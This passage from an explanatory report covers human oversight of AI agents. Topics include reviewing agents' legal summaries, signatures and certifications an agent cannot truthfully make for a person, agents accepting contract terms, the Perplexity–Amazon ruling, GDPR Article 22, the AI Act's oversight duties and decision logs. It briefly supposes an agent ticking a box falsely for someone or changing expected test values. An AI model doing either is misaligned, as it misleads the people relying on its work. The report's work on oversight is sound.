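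A summary should link each statement to the passage that supports it. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) gives an example where the statement that Florida law governs a contract has a reference to paragraph 46. A reviewer can check this in seconds. If the link led only to a 60-page contract, she would have to find the paragraph herself and might not bother.

Software can catch invented quotations by checking that each one appears word for word in the document, but it can't easily check whether the agent understood the passage. Suppose a summary states that the supplier's liability is limited to €50,000 and links to a sentence containing that limit. The quotation is genuine, but the next sentence may say that the limit doesn't apply to injuries caused by defective products. The reviewer's screen should therefore show the surrounding paragraph, along with the contract's definitions of any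 special terms.

Links don't reveal omissions, because a missing statement has no link to check. The lawyer can reduce this risk by giving the agent a fixed list of questions, such as who can end the contract and how much notice they must give. The agent must then answer "not found" where it finds nothing, and a reviewer can sample those answers as she would the contracts with no reported renewal clause.

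A model's explanation of why a document is relevant is weaker evidence than the passage itself. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer and may lead reviewers to rely on it too much.

### Documents that a person should always read

Sampling can show that an agent is reliable on average, but some documents need a person's judgement every time.

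| Document | Why a person should read it |
|---|---|
| Possibly privileged, such as an email asking a lawyer for advice | The other side has no right to see it, and the company can't make them forget it |
| Personal, such as an injured customer's medical record | Disclosure could harm someone who has no say in the review |
| Decisive, such as the engineer's warning about the desk legs | The outcome may depend on a single phrase or on who knew what at the time |
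| In an unfamiliar format, such as handwriting or a spreadsheet | The agent may have read only part of it |

The agent can help find these documents by looking for lawyers' names, medical terms or unusual file types. If the agent can't process a file, the software should send it to a person instead of discarding it. In the earlier Redgrave test, 16 of the 1,600 documents produced an error, and nine of those were relevant. The researchers had already excluded about 6% of the documents for having too little text, too much or none.

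For privileged documents, mistaken disclosure is the worse error. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) treats human review as part of the supervising lawyer's responsibility for the AI's privilege decisions. If 3% of the 12,000 selected documents were privileged and the agent recognised 90% of those, it would correctly flag 324, but the other 36 would go to the customer's lawyers. The supplier's lawyers therefore also need to sample the documents marked "not privileged", and read every one that mentions a lawyer, before they disclose anything.

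## Signatures, declarations and decisions about people

Before the furniture supplier discloses its documents in the lawsuit about the desks, one of its lawyers must sign the disclosure. In a US federal court, her signature certifies under Rule 26(g) that the disclosure is complete and correct to the best of her knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. Although an agent could easily fill in the signature box, the certification is about what the lawyer knows and how she found out. If she made no inquiry, it would be false even if the agent had found every relevant document.

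### Clicks that describe a person

Ticking a box beside "I have read the safety instructions" states a fact about a particular person, whereas submitting an invoice has the same effect whoever does it. The cost rule doesn't help here, because even a highly accurate agent makes a false statement if it ticks the box for a warehouse worker who hasn't read the instructions.

A simple test is to replace "I" with the person's name. If "Daniel Moser has read the safety instructions" isn't true when the agent reaches the box, the agent has to stop.

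| Click | What the agent may prepare | What the named person must do |
|---|---|---|
| "I have read this" | A list of changes since the last version | Read the document itself |
| "I certify that this is true", on an expense claim | The claim lines, each beside its receipt | Confirm that she paid these amounts for work, then sign |
| "I accept these terms" | The terms, with unusual clauses marked | Decide whether to accept them, if she has authority to bind the company |
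| A tester's sign-off | The results, including skipped tests and changed expected values | Decide whether the version is good enough |
| A lawyer's certificate for disclosed documents | The selection, the search criteria and the sample results | Satisfy herself that the search was reasonable, then sign |

The people signing these statements have to do different amounts of work themselves. The lawyer doesn't have to read all 100,000 documents, because a reasonable inquiry can include using a well-tested agent and checking a sample of the documents it discarded. The warehouse worker has to read the instructions, since a summary might leave out an important one. The employee may be the only person who knows whether a taxi ride was for work.

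Sworn statements need the most personal involvement. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model for US state laws, allows electronic signatures on sworn statements but keeps the other requirements for making them. In its example, a court clerk administers the oath in the same room as the signer and watches her sign. Many states have since allowed some of these procedures to take place by video call, but a person still has to take the oath.

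### When an agent accepts terms

Accepting terms is different because a contract can bind a company even if nobody there has read it. Suppose the furniture supplier's agent orders steel brackets from an online shop and ticks "I agree" beside terms that send all disputes to private arbitration. In most of the United States, the company probably couldn't avoid those terms by showing that no employee saw them.

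According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 states have adopted the 1999 model law. Under its section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions. An agent can also form a contract with a person. The drafters explain in their comment that the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine. Section 9 treats the agent's act as its user's act. For example, if a computer programmed to reorder stock sends an order bearing its owner's name, both the order and the signature count as the owner's.

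The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset rules. They foresaw that AI might one day let a program learn and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

A company may have fewer legal ways to undo its agent's mistake than a person has to undo her own. Someone who orders 100 brackets instead of 10 from an automated shop can avoid the order under section 10 if the shop gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must notify the shop promptly, return the goods as instructed and not have benefited from them. The drafters' comment limits this right to human errors. If the buyer's agent makes the mistake, the outcome usually depends on the general law of mistake and the parties' contract.

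Other legal systems are moving in a similar direction. Under a model law from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person using it, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome alone doesn't change this. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission was considering integrating it into EU law or issuing recommendations and voluntary contract terms. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a May 2026 draft, offers such terms for businesses, but the European Law Institute had not yet approved it.

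Under the UK consumer regulator's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a business is as responsible for its agent as for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. Fines for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

Recent US rulings on acceptance boxes involve boxes ticked by people, not AI agents. In Portes v. Polaris Industries, a 2025 case described by the National Law Review, a woman argued that she hadn't knowingly agreed to an arbitration clause. The court enforced the clause because she had ticked a box on a tablet to say she had read the agreement. Ticking such a box can therefore bind someone who hasn't read the agreement.

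Whether a user is bound by online terms also depends on how the screen presents them. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026), a law firm article, describes a case in which a consumer wasn't bound by an arbitration clause because the link to the terms wasn't conspicuous enough. In another case, users of the same service got different results because they had seen different screens. It's unclear how a court would apply this to an agent, which may read a small link that most people would overlook. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* raises the related question of whether the user accepts the terms when she configures the agent or when the agent later clicks.

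The most prominent 2026 ruling on agents concerns access to a website. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon. The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products off Amazon's store, and a lower court ordered Perplexity to stop.

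In August, a federal appeals court lifted that order. It concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, because the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the ruling is narrow, covering only access under a federal computer-crime law and its Californian counterpart and leaving other claims open. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that in September the court left the ruling in place.

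The ruling may reassure Perplexity more than it reassures users. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. In comments added to McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users themselves. An office that sends an agent to a supplier's website should therefore check whether the site's terms allow agents.

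The company can avoid some of these disputes by letting the agent accept only terms that an authorised person has already approved. The software can store the approved text, compare it with the text on the page and stop the agent if they differ. It should also save the agent's instructions and a screenshot taken when the agent clicks, because either could matter if someone later disputes who accepted what.

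### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a family the childcare grant would have such an effect.

Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she must at least be able to give her view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

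Under guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee press the final button. The employee's involvement has to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the software's result without influencing it doesn't count as human involvement. A sign-off lasting 1.2 seconds, as ProPublica reported and Cigna disputes, would be very unlikely to meet this standard.

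The EU Court of Justice went further in a December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score, which estimates how likely a person is to repay. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost every application for a consumer loan. The judges also worried about a gap in protection, because the lender wouldn't normally know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it.

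If the city's agent marks each grant application "approve" or "refuse" and the official nearly always follows the mark, the mark could count as the decision under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, even if the official's name is on the letter. A court might analyse an agent inside the city differently because SCHUFA was a separate company, but the guidelines on token involvement could well lead to the same result.

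The share of deliberately planted errors the official catches would be better evidence of real involvement than how often she agrees with the agent. Like an approval rate, her rate of agreement doesn't settle the question.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser rules, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". To judge this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. An organisation may generally make automated decisions with significant effects if it informs the people affected, lets them give their views and contest the decision, and provides human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

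The UK approach relies more on people challenging decisions after they are made. This is a weakness because, judging by the US insurance figures, most people probably never appeal. A British city could perhaps lawfully automate refusals of the childcare grant, but it would then have to look for wrong refusals itself.

### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable these overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

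Organisations that use such systems also have a duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the childcare grant, this means the official needs the power to overrule the agent and enough time from her manager to use that power.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since someone can know about the bias and still approve the wrong entry. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. This resembles double entry if the second person doesn't see the first one's answer.

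The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include access to public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law. The duties don't apply to systems covered by the exemption for narrow procedural and preparatory tasks. The GDPR already applies, so a city that uses an agent for grant decisions already needs meaningful human review.

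### Who takes the blame

Rules that require a human reviewer can leave that person with the blame for a system she couldn't control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. The operator, however, may absorb the blame and so protect the system and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A control room light seemed to show that a valve had closed, but it meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The valve was stuck open. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although their display was misleading.

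In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Green argues that the policies also do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier to justify a faulty system and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that the burden of overseeing AI agents now falls almost entirely on users, who have virtually none of the tools they would need.

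The childcare official could easily end up in this position if she has only 35 seconds to review each flag. When she confirms a wrong flag, the record will show her name, though a manager set the pace and a vendor built the agent.

The law appears to put most of the liability on organisations. The GDPR places duties on the organisation responsible for the data, and the AI Act places them on the system's provider and the organisation using it. Professionals who sign in their own name are more exposed. Under Rule 26(g), a court can penalise the lawyer who signed an improper certificate, her client or both. Even when an organisation bears the legal liability, it can still discipline an official for a mistake that the workload made likely.

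Another reply is that removing the reviewer could leave the applicant worse off. The mother with the €300 bonus needs someone who can listen to her explanation and make an exception. Green's proposal takes some account of this. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review the plan before it took effect.

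Green's objection is hard to answer when a rule requires only that a person be present. It is weaker against rules that also require authority, competence and time, but even these don't set a minimum catch rate or a maximum number of cases per hour. A city could train its official and give her full authority, and she could still miss most of the agent's errors. If the city tests its officials with seeded errors and finds that they miss 70% of wrong flags when they spend 35 seconds on each, managers can no longer plausibly blame her for the next one she misses. They would have to give her more time, improve the screen or stop using the agent for these cases.

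### A record that shows who decided what

To assign responsibility fairly, the city needs a record of each decision and the conditions in which the official made it. Suppose the agent recommends refusing the mother's grant because her payslip shows €2,700, and the official overrules it. (The details are illustrative.)

| What to record | Entry for this case |
|---|---|
| Who decided | The official, under her own login, with authority to grant exceptions |
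| What the screen showed | A saved copy with field 14, the payslip line, rule 3 and the agent's recommendation |
| For how long | 10:42:05 to 10:45:20, her 12th case that day |
| What she changed | Countable income from €2,700 to €2,400, and "refuse" to "approve" |
| Why | The bonus was a single payment, which the employer confirmed by phone |
| What the agent did | Its log, under its own account, with its instructions and model version |

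The agent needs its own account, both to limit what it can do and to keep this record accurate. If it worked under the official's login, all its entries would be logged under her name, and nobody could later tell whether she or the agent had recommended the refusal. The saved copy of the screen matters because the underlying data may change. If the applicant uploads a corrected payslip in May, the case file will no longer show what the official saw in April.

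A log is useful only if someone can act on it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, describe a log as evidence within a procedure that lets someone question a decision and require a correction. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they examined, 37 clearly described monitoring records. Only six clearly described where the agent stops for a check, two clearly described how to recover from a wrong action, and one clearly described how to challenge the result. They chose detailed sources rather than a representative sample, and companies may have controls they don't publish. Still, a buyer should ask a vendor about corrections and appeals as well as logs.

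Different readers also need different parts of the record. An auditor may need the agent's full log, but the mother needs to know which decision concerned her, who is responsible for it and how to have it corrected. The city can put a case number on her letter so that its staff can find the full record.

The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The city should keep the rest of the record at least until the appeal deadline has passed. But the screen copies contain payslips and the timings amount to surveillance of the official, so the city should limit who can see them and delete them once nobody needs them.

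Even a complete record can't prove that the official thought about the case. It shows that the payslip was on her screen for three minutes and 15 seconds, but she may have spent three of those minutes on the phone about something else. A login doesn't prove that she was at the desk, since a colleague could have used her unlocked computer.

A written reason is somewhat better evidence, especially if it contains a fact that wasn't on the screen, such as the employer's confirmation. A reason picked from a menu adds little, because an official can choose one as quickly as she can press Allow. If the agent drafts the reason for her to sign, the reason is evidence only of what the agent wrote.
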